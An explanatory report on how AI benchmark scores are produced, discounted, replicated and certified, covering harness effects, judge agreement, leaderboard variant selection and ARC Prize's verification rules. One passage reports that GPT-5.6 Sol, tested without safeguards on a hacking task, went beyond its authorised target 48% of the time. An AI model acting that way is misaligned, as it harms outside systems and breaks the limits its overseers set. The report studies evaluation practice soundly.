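# Independent certification of AI evaluation results and the reliability of juries

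## How an AI test result is produced and who can vouch for it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) measure their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring a system's performance. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and customers, investors and governments use them when deciding what to buy, fund or restrict. Often the company that built the model also ran the test. One remedy is independent certification, in which an outside body runs or checks the test under rules it has published and vouches for the result. This is simplest when a task has a known right answer. Many tasks have none, so people or other AI models have to judge the output, either alone or as a jury.

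### From model to published number

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% for the new model, against 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A score like this applies to one version of a model under one group of settings. OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through its API, the interface through which outside software calls the model, and warns that ChatGPT itself may give slightly different output. The tester also picks a reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Each row of OpenAI's table gives "the maximum at any effort", without the setting that produced it. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's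 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores at all six settings. Under the conditions that produced the 99.9%, they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and averaged 98.3%, so the best score was 1.6 points above the average. That difference hardly matters so close to 100%. On a test where scores vary more, reporting the maximum inflates the result more, and the reader cannot correct for it. New versions also come out quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented a successor by mid-November, and the September score does not apply to it.

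The choice of harness, the software around a model that sets its prompts, tools, memory and budget, affected this result most. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and relies on the model to write notes on anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense a long history instead of cutting it off. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, and the adapter run cost less ($18,817 against $26,098). With reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter run still reached 96.7%.

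OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much here. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. The oldest moves also dropped out of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Switching on the two memory features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the harness all the credit, which goes a little too far. Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same features, though on a different set of games, so Astra must have contributed a good deal to its 99.9%, which measures the model and harness together. ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things: how models compare on equal terms, and how well a model does with the memory management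 its maker designed for it. A company that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own products may reasonably care more about the second.

Control over the test items varies by benchmark. ARC Prize publishes some of its games and withholds others. The 99.9% score comes from a semi-private set, which passes through a developer's servers during a test and which the developer agrees not to retain. On other benchmarks, the developer decides which items to run and how long to allow for them. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, because of infrastructure trouble. In the Astra announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a new test of hacking skill because of a 300-turn limit. It scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. OpenAI explains this in a footnote but lists the 5.5% score in the table.

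The 99.9% measures how efficiently Astra played, not the share of games it finished. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level of each game, the median number of actions among those who completed it. The score compares the model's actions with that baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% by the same measure.

OpenAI attached a footnote about the harness to its ARC-AGI-3 figure, but the comparison that spread was 99.9% against 7.8%, even though the 7.8% came from the standard harness. On equal terms, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%. Constantin acknowledges that The Next Web, which published the article, had also carried the 99.9% comparison. OpenAI also revised five of its published metrics after the launch.

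Readers of other results usually have less information. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders had provided 16.6% of these settings on average and developers 0.0%. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had reports from more than one party. Among 181 groups of results in which different organisations had reported the same metric, 94 showed a gap above the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of those gaps may be sampling noise, which the threshold does not account for, but a reader who sees only one report would not know that a gap existed.

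### Answer keys, programs and judges

An answer key is enough to score a test when each question has one right answer that somebody wrote down in advance. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Software picks the letter out of the model's reply and compares it with the key. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.0%, or about 190 questions out of 198.

A program can score work that has many acceptable forms, as long as a machine can test whether the work succeeded. For example, software counts the actions in ARC-AGI-3, and a test suite runs the model's code in SWE-bench Verified, so nobody needs to read the code.

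When no mechanical check decides the result, a person or AI model, called a judge, evaluates the output. OpenAI used its own model GPT-5.4 as the judge when it tested its competitor Anthropic's Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a health benchmark. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a ranking by an outside testing firm, the judges were people, who rated interactive 3D scenes that models had built.

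Whether a program can check an AI's answer or a judge is needed depends on what is being checked. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, draw the line at interpretation. A preset rule can check the arithmetic of a drug dose, but checking whether a doctor's note captured what mattered in the visit requires reading the source. Some tests combine an answer key with a judge. In the benchmark SimpleQA, a second AI model extracts the answer and grades it against the key, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of such a model can change a score considerably.

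Some of the most consequential AI outputs need judges because no answer key covers them. With the Astra launch, OpenAI published two proofs about the gaps between prime numbers. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, where the previous bound was 240. No key could have contained that result, because it was new, and the proof establishes the bound only if every step holds. If a proof exists only in prose, a reader who can follow it has to check it. If somebody translates it into a formal language, a program can verify the steps, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the prose claims.

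A long report can omit something important even if every sentence in it is true. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI-written note that leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Safety arguments are also hard to check because they cover situations that were never tested. In one OpenAI evaluation, models faced a hacking task that was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. These events are easy to count, but deciding how far the count supports OpenAI's statement that Astra is its most aligned model requires judgement about untested situations.

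Judges will probably matter more over time. Epoch AI considers the classic recipe for a benchmark, which included easy grading, obsolete now that models score near the top of such tests. It proposes giving up easy grading as one way forward.

### Who ran the test, and who answers for it

A test result can be self-reported, replicated or certified. A self-reported result is one that a developer obtained and published about its own system. A replicated result is one that someone other than the developer obtained by running the test again. A certified result is one that a named independent body, the certifier, obtained or checked under a published procedure and vouches for.

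A single table can include both self-reported and certified results. In OpenAI's table, Astra's 96.0% on GPQA Diamond is self-reported. The 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is certified because ARC Prize ran the test itself, under a written policy that lets it invalidate a score and remove it later. The 62.7% that OpenAI's table omits is also certified.

Other industries have a settled vocabulary for the people behind a test. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed:

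| Assessment | Who performs it | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| First-party | The organisation that provides the object, or anyone acting for it and under its control | OpenAI tests Astra |
| Second-party | Someone with a user's interest in the object | A hospital tests Astra before buying access |
| Third-party | Someone independent of the provider and without a user's interest | ARC Prize tests Astra |

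An outside consultant whom the provider controls is still a first party under this standard. Whether an evaluation is first-party therefore depends on who controlled the work, not on whose name is on the chapter. This distinction matters when reading documents such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which presents evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research alongside the company's own. The standard uses "certification" only for a third party's statement that an object meets stated requirements, and "declaration" for the provider's own statement. A third party's statement about the competence and impartiality of a testing or certifying body is called "accreditation".

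ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and define impartiality separately as objectivity about the outcome. A tester can therefore be independent without being impartial. For example, when OpenAI tests Claude, it neither provides Claude nor, in that role, uses it, so a literal reading would make it a third party, but it has an obvious stake in how its competitor scores.

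Certifying a score also establishes much less than certifying a system. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the AI Security Institute took its present name in February 2025, the institute's staff judged the science too young for outside tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe. They still saw value in such tests as a check on companies' claims.

### Error, shared error and agreement

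Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Another 100 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates how much scores typically vary because of which questions happened to be chosen. For a share p of correct answers on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The usual margin of uncertainty is two standard errors either way, which gives a range of 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

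Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 1.4 points, and Claude Opus 5 scored 93.7% in the same table, with a standard error of 1.7. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the 2.3-point gap has a standard error of about 2.2, so it is weak evidence that Astra is better. A question-by-question comparison could be more precise. Epoch AI had the same problem when it varied the prompts and sampling settings for an open model. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant.

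The formula accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model with the same harness and tasks scored 6 points higher on a programming benchmark when its containers had unlimited computing resources instead of strictly enforced limits. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points on such tests unless the setups are documented and matched. The 37-point gap between Astra's two harnesses is far larger than any standard error.

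Judges add errors of their own, and their agreement is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same ones. Suppose two judges each rule pass or fail on 100 outputs and are each wrong on 10. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 1 output, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If they are both wrong on 6 instead, their errors are correlated. When both judges have the same error rate, the correlation is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, here (0.06 − 0.01)/(0.10 − 0.01) = 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The judges now agree on 92 outputs instead of 82, so they look more dependable, but 6 of the 92 agreed verdicts are wrong, compared with 1 of the 82. Abou Mrad and colleagues caution that AI judges from different model families may still share errors, and cite an evaluation in which such judges agreed with one another more than with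 physicians.

Plain agreement misleads in another way when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two parties would reach by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct a case in which clinicians and an AI judge both label 100 notes as safe or unsafe:

| | Clinicians: unsafe | Clinicians: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
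| **Judge: unsafe** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Judge: safe** | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two parties agree on 90 of the 100 notes. If each had said "unsafe" at random half the time, they would be expected to agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of them. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Now suppose that only 5 of the 100 notes are unsafe, and the judge misses all five and raises five false alarms on safe notes. Agreement is still 90%, because both sides call the other 90 notes safe. Chance agreement has risen to 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = −0.05, slightly worse than guessing. A hospital that saw only the 90% would not know that the judge had caught none of the unsafe notes.

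Kappa measures only whether two judges agree, so two judges with the same wrong idea can score very well on it. Anyone who wants to act on a published AI result therefore has to decide whose result should count and, where a jury had to decide, how far to trust its verdict.

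## What a developer's own result is worth as evidence

A self-reported result can be informative without being authoritative. It is informative if it changes a sensible reader's estimate of the system. It would be authoritative if it settled a question that other people have to act on, such as which model ranks first, who wins a prize, whether a system has crossed a danger threshold or whether a company has met a legal duty. The developer usually has a stake in those decisions, and outsiders rarely know exactly how it produced the result.

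Discounting self-reports is better than the two simpler policies of ignoring them or taking them at face value. Ignoring them often leaves a reader with no figure, because usually only one party has reported on a given model and benchmark, as Reuel and colleagues found. Taking them at face value favours whichever developer reports most generously. Simple arithmetic shows how much a discounted report is worth.

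### Discounting a reported score

Suppose a developer reports a score of 73 on a test, with a standard error of 2. Before the report, a reader expected a score of about 60 with a standard deviation (SD) of 5, so the reader put about 95% probability on a score between 50 and 70. The developer's earlier reported scores exceeded those from independent reruns by 4 points on average, with an SD of 3. These numbers are invented, but the method works with real ones.

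The reader first subtracts the usual inflation, which leaves 69. Both the inflation and the test itself make this figure uncertain. If the two errors are unrelated, their variances add to 3² + 2² = 13, which gives an SD of 3.6. The reader then averages 69 with the original expectation of 60, weighting each by one over its variance. The weights are 1/13 = 0.077 for the report and 1/25 = 0.040 for the expectation. The result is (0.077 × 69 + 0.040 × 60)/0.117 = 65.9, with an SD of √(1/0.117) = 2.9.

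Now suppose that a rule applies to systems with a true score above 70:

| Treatment of the report | Estimate | SD | Chance that the true score exceeds 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 60 | 5 | 2% |
| Discount it | 65.9 | 2.9 | 8% |
| Accept it | 73 | 2 | 93% |

The discounted report moves the estimate by almost 6 points and removes two fifths of the uncertainty. The plausible range is still about 60 to 72, which includes scores on both sides of the threshold. A regulator should neither apply nor waive the rule on this evidence alone.

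A longer test by the same developer would not help much. Even with unlimited questions, the SD would fall only to 2.6, because the reader would still not know how much this particular report is inflated. An independent run with a standard error of 2 and no inflation would bring the SD down to 1.9 without the developer's report.

The hardest number to obtain is how much developers' past scores were inflated, because it requires developer and independent scores for the same models. The gap may also change over time. Epoch AI once measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% on GPQA Diamond, give or take 3 points, while Anthropic had claimed 65%. Epoch attributed the difference to test settings, which developers often leave out of their reports. In a later review of benchmarking practice, Epoch found that developers' scores on the same test matched independent runs, so anyone still subtracting 10 points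 would have underrated the newer models.

### Reporting the best of several attempts

A developer can inflate a score without misstating anything. Suppose it has ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 70, and tests each with a standard error of 2. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer reports only the highest score, it will report 70 + 1.54 × 2 = 73.1 on average. With two variants the average would be 71.1, and with 27 it would be 74.0.

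In practice the variants differ in quality too. If their true scores have a mean of 70 and an SD of 2, the variant with the highest test score out of ten will on average score 74.4 on the test and have a true score of 72.2. The developer has then found a better-than-average model but overstated its score by an average of 2.2 points.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, compare the replies of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating. Before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 private variants during the study period. Developers could choose which variant to release and leave the other scores unpublished. These results were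 not self-reported, but having an outsider run the test does not prevent inflation if the developer still chooses which result to publish.

Several employees of Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard, co-wrote the study. The researchers tested the effect with Cohere's own models. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

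LMArena, the organisation behind the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margins of error. That is true, since each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way. But a developer who picks the higher score benefits from this noise. If those are 95% margins, choosing the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average.

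The size of the effect with many variants is less clear. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks as new votes arrive. It argued that any larger gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

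Much of this dispute arises because the two sides measure different things. The simulation measures the whole rise in the best score, which would be 4.4 points in the example with unequal variants, while LMArena's estimate counts only the part due to luck, which would be 2.2. LMArena's figure is the better guide to how far a published rating overstates a model's true rating on the site. But a variant can be truly better at winning votes there without being better at much else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena notes that an AI judge scored that test, so the experiment does not show how human voters would have reacted.

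The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model that developers tested anonymously before release has a preliminary score until it collects enough new votes. To have a model listed before its general release, a developer must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired. It did not adopt two of the study's main proposals, which were to publish every private score permanently and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

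Votes collected after a developer chooses a variant cannot have influenced that choice, so they help correct for any luck that inflated the variant's score. But if the earlier votes stay in the average, an equal number of new votes only halves the inflation. Readers also still cannot see how many variants the developer tried and dropped.

### When the model or the test conditions changed

Some of the best-known gaps between an announced score and a later one had other causes. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, an older puzzle benchmark than the one Astra played. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% within the benchmark's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*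 (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

The same outside organisation ran both tests, so misreporting cannot explain this gap. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, with less computing power per question and extra tuning for chat and product use. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released version on it directly. The December scores were accurate for the preview, but a customer who expected them from the April product would have overestimated its score by at least 20 points.

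The same tests show how a result can mislead when some answers are missing. At high reasoning effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing tasks as failures would give about 30%. The answers that came back first were more often correct, so the 37 were not a fair sample, and ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. If a developer published the 82% without the number of missing answers, the figure would be true, but readers could not use it to judge how well the model did on the full set.

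FrontierMath, a set of difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI built, is a less clear case. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% in OpenAI's December demonstration, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch tested o3 itself after the April release and got about 10%, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI’s o3*. The 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of problems, since it would be about four times its standard error if the two runs used separate sets of 180 and 290 problems.

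Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for its disagreements with OpenAI: a more powerful harness, more computing power during the test, or a different subset of the problems. A fourth possible reason is that the model changed between December and April. Epoch did not accuse OpenAI of misreporting, and OpenAI had itself published a lower figure. Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out that the announcements of o3 and its smaller sibling o3-mini each contained two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. For o3, the lower score was close to what Epoch later measured.

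OpenAI's fault was not explaining how it got its higher scores. Glazer did not know whether they came from extreme computing budgets, extra tools, a majority vote over many attempts or some combination, and was "pretty sure" that nobody could get that performance through public access. For o3-mini, the essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* cites 32% from OpenAI, while Epoch got 11%. Without OpenAI's settings, a reader cannot tell whether any version a customer could buy would score 32%.

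OpenAI's access to the problems made its result harder to interpret. The company had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI could see the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50, which Epoch was still finalising. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Neither the access nor the gap in scores shows that OpenAI broke that agreement, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

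In June 2026, Epoch released a new version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. OpenAI's scores and Epoch's independent scores on the older version therefore both rest partly on faulty questions. This is a reason to treat an outside result as another measurement with its own errors, even if its author has less to gain from a high score.

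### When outsiders understate a model

A good argument for developers running their own tests is that they know best how to get strong performance out of their models. An outsider who picks the wrong settings will report a weakness the model does not have. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored low when it was tested without its memory features.

A model's score depends partly on how the test is run. Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user, the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use. In another case, the setting for reasoning effort never reached a cloud service, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

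Testers also run into limits and technical failures. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) tenfold for FrontierMath, because models were increasingly exceeding the old one. In an earlier run, it had marked Gemini 2.5 Pro wrong on 21 of 290 problems because the connection to Google's service kept failing. Google could presumably have avoided those failures in its own test.

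How much these errors matter depends on how the result is used. A buyer loses money if the score is too high, but someone checking whether a model can help with a cyberattack should worry more about a score that is too low. If a developer reports that its model succeeded at a dangerous task, an outsider's failure to reproduce the result is weak reassurance, because the developer may have used the model better. A developer's report that its model failed at such a task deserves more scepticism, since the company benefits from that result and may not have tried very hard.

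The argument from expertise is also weaker for comparisons between models. A developer knows how to get the most out of its own model, but it knows less about its competitors' models and has little incentive to spend weeks tuning them. Giving every model a custom harness does not fully solve this. Epoch AI warns that such tuning can adapt the setup to the test itself and, like ARC Prize, favours a standard harness for comparing models. A developer's own result is mainly useful for showing what the best systems can do.

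### What a missing result reveals

A well-known argument from economics implies that it is also informative when a developer publishes nothing. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers assume that a seller who shows no proof has average quality, 50. Every seller above 50 then gains by showing proof. The remaining sellers average 25, so those above 25 gain by showing proof as well. This continues until only the very worst sellers have no reason to disclose, and buyers can treat silence as bad news.

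If this argument held for AI, governments would have little need to force developers to publish test results. But it requires that buyers can check the evidence, that sellers can show it at little cost, and that buyers know the seller has it. These conditions often don't hold for AI developers.

If buyers cannot check a claim, a seller with a quality of 40 can claim 90, and honest sellers gain little by reporting their quality. Most published AI results lack at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. With FrontierMath, an outsider would also need the problems, and Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the ones OpenAI had commissioned. Independent testing can make claims checkable, so a developer with a strong result can prove it without revealing the questions to everyone.

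The fee for running a test usually matters less to a developer than the consequences of disclosing the result. A full description of the setup may help competitors, and a high score on a dangerous skill may attract regulators. In the example above, suppose that disclosure sets a seller back by the equivalent of 10 points of quality. Sellers below 20 will then stay silent. Their average is 10, so a seller at exactly 20 gains nothing by losing 10 points to be recognised as a 20. A larger loss would keep better sellers silent too, and a seller with a bad result would be grouped with them.

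The third premise fails most clearly for private tests. Suppose only half of the sellers have any evidence, and buyers cannot tell which half. Ronald Dye analysed this kind of case in 1985. With the same even spread of quality, sellers whose evidence shows less than about 41 stay silent, and buyers estimate every silent seller at about 41. A seller whose evidence shows a quality of 5 can therefore pass for one who never ran a test.

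How much a reader can infer from a missing result therefore depends on the benchmark. Any large developer can run GPQA Diamond in an afternoon, so leaving it out of a launch announcement is mildly suspicious, unless scores have become too high to be interesting. Readers can infer nothing from the omission of an internal test that nobody outside the company knows about. Outsiders didn't know about Meta's 27 variants until Singh and colleagues collected thousands of individual contests from the website and worked out which developers the anonymous models belonged to.

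### Reporting rules that help

If developers had to list the tests they ran, readers could infer more from a missing result and could also correct for selection. A reader who knows that a developer tried ten roughly equal variants, each scored with a standard error of 2 points, can subtract 3.1 points from the best score. If the developer tests the winner again on new questions and reports only that second score, readers don't need to correct for the choice among variants. A developer could still leave failed attempts off its list. A website like Arena doesn't have to rely on the developer's honesty, because it hosts the tests and can count them.

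Readers also need to know the settings used to produce a result. The *Evaluation Cards* system from Reuel and colleagues collects existing public records about a result and flags missing settings, thin documentation, the reporter's relationship to the developer and disagreements with other reports. It also specifies what a score refers to. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a particular 500-problem version, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The system accepts incomplete entries because a form that required every detail might go unused. However, it cannot make anyone supply the missing information, and for the median benchmark only 10.7% of the documentation fields had an entry.

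Even a well-documented self-report can mislead if it appears next to independent results. Anyone can submit a method for solving ARC Prize's puzzles to its community leaderboard. ARC Prize collects a score and a cost with each submission but displays neither, and calls self-reported scores "untrustworthy by design". It does not run the submitted code or check the results on its semi-private puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, it derives the score from a scorecard that submitters must link to, but does not display this score either. The site shows only scores from ARC Prize's own verified testing programme. Developers can still publish their results elsewhere, and in its *Official Testing Policy* ARC Prize asks them to state which data they used, how they tested and that ARC Prize did not verify the result.

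Hiding self-reported scores discards some information, since a careful reader could discount them and still learn from them. For a public leaderboard, hiding them is probably still the right choice, because people compare the numbers side by side and forget the labels, as happened with the footnote about Astra's harness. A researcher or a government agency can instead keep self-reported results in a separate column, with the settings and the number of variants tried, and use them to decide which claims are worth testing independently.

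## What a certified result states

A certificate records one test of one system, and a named body takes responsibility for that record. If the certificate doesn't describe the test, its score is no easier to interpret than one reported by the developer. A complete certificate has eight parts, which the table shows for the 99.9% score that ARC Prize certified for GPT-6 Astra.

| Part | Why a reader needs it | GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% |
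|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Someone has to answer for errors | ARC Prize Foundation |
| Model version | Developers update models without renaming them | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort |
| Harness | It can change a score as much as the model does | Provider Adapter |
| Items | Models may have trained on public items | ARC-AGI-3 semi-private set |
| Procedure | Outsiders can check whether the issuer followed it | Published policy and test code, one run |
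| Result and uncertainty | Small differences may be chance | 99.9%, no margin given |
| Date | Later changes fall outside the certificate | September 2026 |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A result may turn out to be invalid | Breaking the policy, for example by targeting the hidden games |

"GPT-6 Astra" is a product name, and a more exact entry would identify the build. ARC Prize's overview table, *Results*, does this for some models. It lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from September separately from a 17 October build, with scores of 72.9% and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the static puzzle benchmark that preceded ARC-AGI-3.

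The missing margin matters more on ARC-AGI-2, whose semi-private set has only 120 tasks (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2%, a difference of about two tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the order of the two models could easily be due to chance. Even the 5-point gap between the DeepSeek builds could be due to chance. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a confidence interval to every score and voiding any benchmark result whose contamination score, a measure of test material that reached the model's training data, is 0.40 or higher. The evaluator then records the skill as unmeasured instead of giving it a zero.

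A date also helps readers follow revisions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's published hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later back to 4.2%. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. A certifier can do this by keeping the old entry visible and dating the correction.

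### Certificates, replications, audits and licences

Older industries divide testing and certification between two kinds of organisation, each with its own standard. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories. A laboratory's report identifies the item and the method, gives the results, and states that they apply only to the items tested. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. A certification body reviews the evidence, which may come from a laboratory, and someone who took no part in the evaluation decides whether the product meets a stated requirement. The body can later suspend or withdraw the certificate.

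Astra's 99.9% is a certified result in the broader sense, but it is closer to a laboratory report than to a product certificate, because ARC Prize measured a score and did not declare that Astra had met a requirement.

A certifier takes continuing responsibility for a result, while someone who runs a replication provides a second measurement but may have no obligation to correct it. For example, when Epoch AI tested o3 on FrontierMath and got about 10%, the result was useful evidence whether or not Epoch had a procedure for withdrawing it.

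The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by what they contribute to a developer's own safety work:

- Confirmation checks the developer's assessment. The outsider may rerun the tests, review the methods or examine whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.
- Robustness work tests the same safety claims with methods that the outsider chooses, including attempts to break the model's safeguards.
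- Supplementation provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

The Forum did not match these functions to the terms used in standards, and the two do not correspond one to one. For example, confirmation by rerunning a test may produce a replicated or a certified result, depending on whether the outsider takes responsibility for the result. Robustness work may reveal more about a safety claim, but its scores are hard to compare with the developer's because the method differs. Supplementation counts as first-party work if the developer directs the outside experts.

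An audit of a company covers much more than the score on a benchmark certificate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define such an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. They warn that an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the company. For instance, the flagship product may be well controlled while staff use a riskier internal model with broader permissions. Strong protection for the public product also does little good if thieves can copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from a poorly guarded server. A benchmark certificate does not cover the company's practices, its internal models or the security of its servers.

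A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A regulator may ask for certified results before it grants one, but it still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because a test score cannot determine that.

### How ARC Prize certifies a score

The foundation introduced its ARC Prize Verified programme because developers and others used different data and prompting for the scores they reported themselves, which made the scores hard to compare. In the first step, choosing models, ARC Prize generally requires the provider of a commercial model to have more than $10 million in monthly revenue. It reasons that paying customers push a large company to build models that do more than solve ARC puzzles. This rule shuts out young companies, so the lack of a certificate is weak evidence about a model's ability.

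Independent builders can also post an open-source system on the community leaderboard, and the foundation's board may pick it for verification if the claim is extraordinary. ARC Prize then reviews the code, replaces the public tasks with hidden ones and runs the system through a notebook on Kaggle, a data science platform. The run has to finish within 12 hours without manual repairs.

For a commercial model, the tester writes a configuration file that fixes the model name, the reasoning levels and the token limits. By default, models get no extra tools, including web search, which could leak the hidden tasks. The test uses the semi-private set. If a technical fault prevents a complete result at some reasoning level, ARC Prize says it has left that level out and explains why.

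ARC Prize runs each configuration once, and its policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000. All twelve Astra runs it published for ARC-AGI-3 cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. The policy notes that some earlier verified submissions may not meet its current criteria, but it lists no exception for these runs. A certifier that departs from its procedure should say so on the certificate. The overspending does not make the scores wrong, but a lower budget might have produced lower ones.

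ARC Prize publishes results for a public model within 30 days of finishing the test, and for an unreleased model within 30 days of its release. Sponsors cannot impose a longer embargo, so a company that releases a model cannot hide a poor score. However, there is no deadline for a variant that the company drops. ARC Prize tells developers not to use its tests as a development tool, but the policy sets no maximum number of private tests.

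Three outside academics review the policy and the general method. They do not check each result, so their approval is evidence that the procedure is sensible, not that a particular run followed it. A developer with a verified score may display a badge beside it. The badge must be at least 30 pixels high, and the rules do not require the developer to name the harness next to it.

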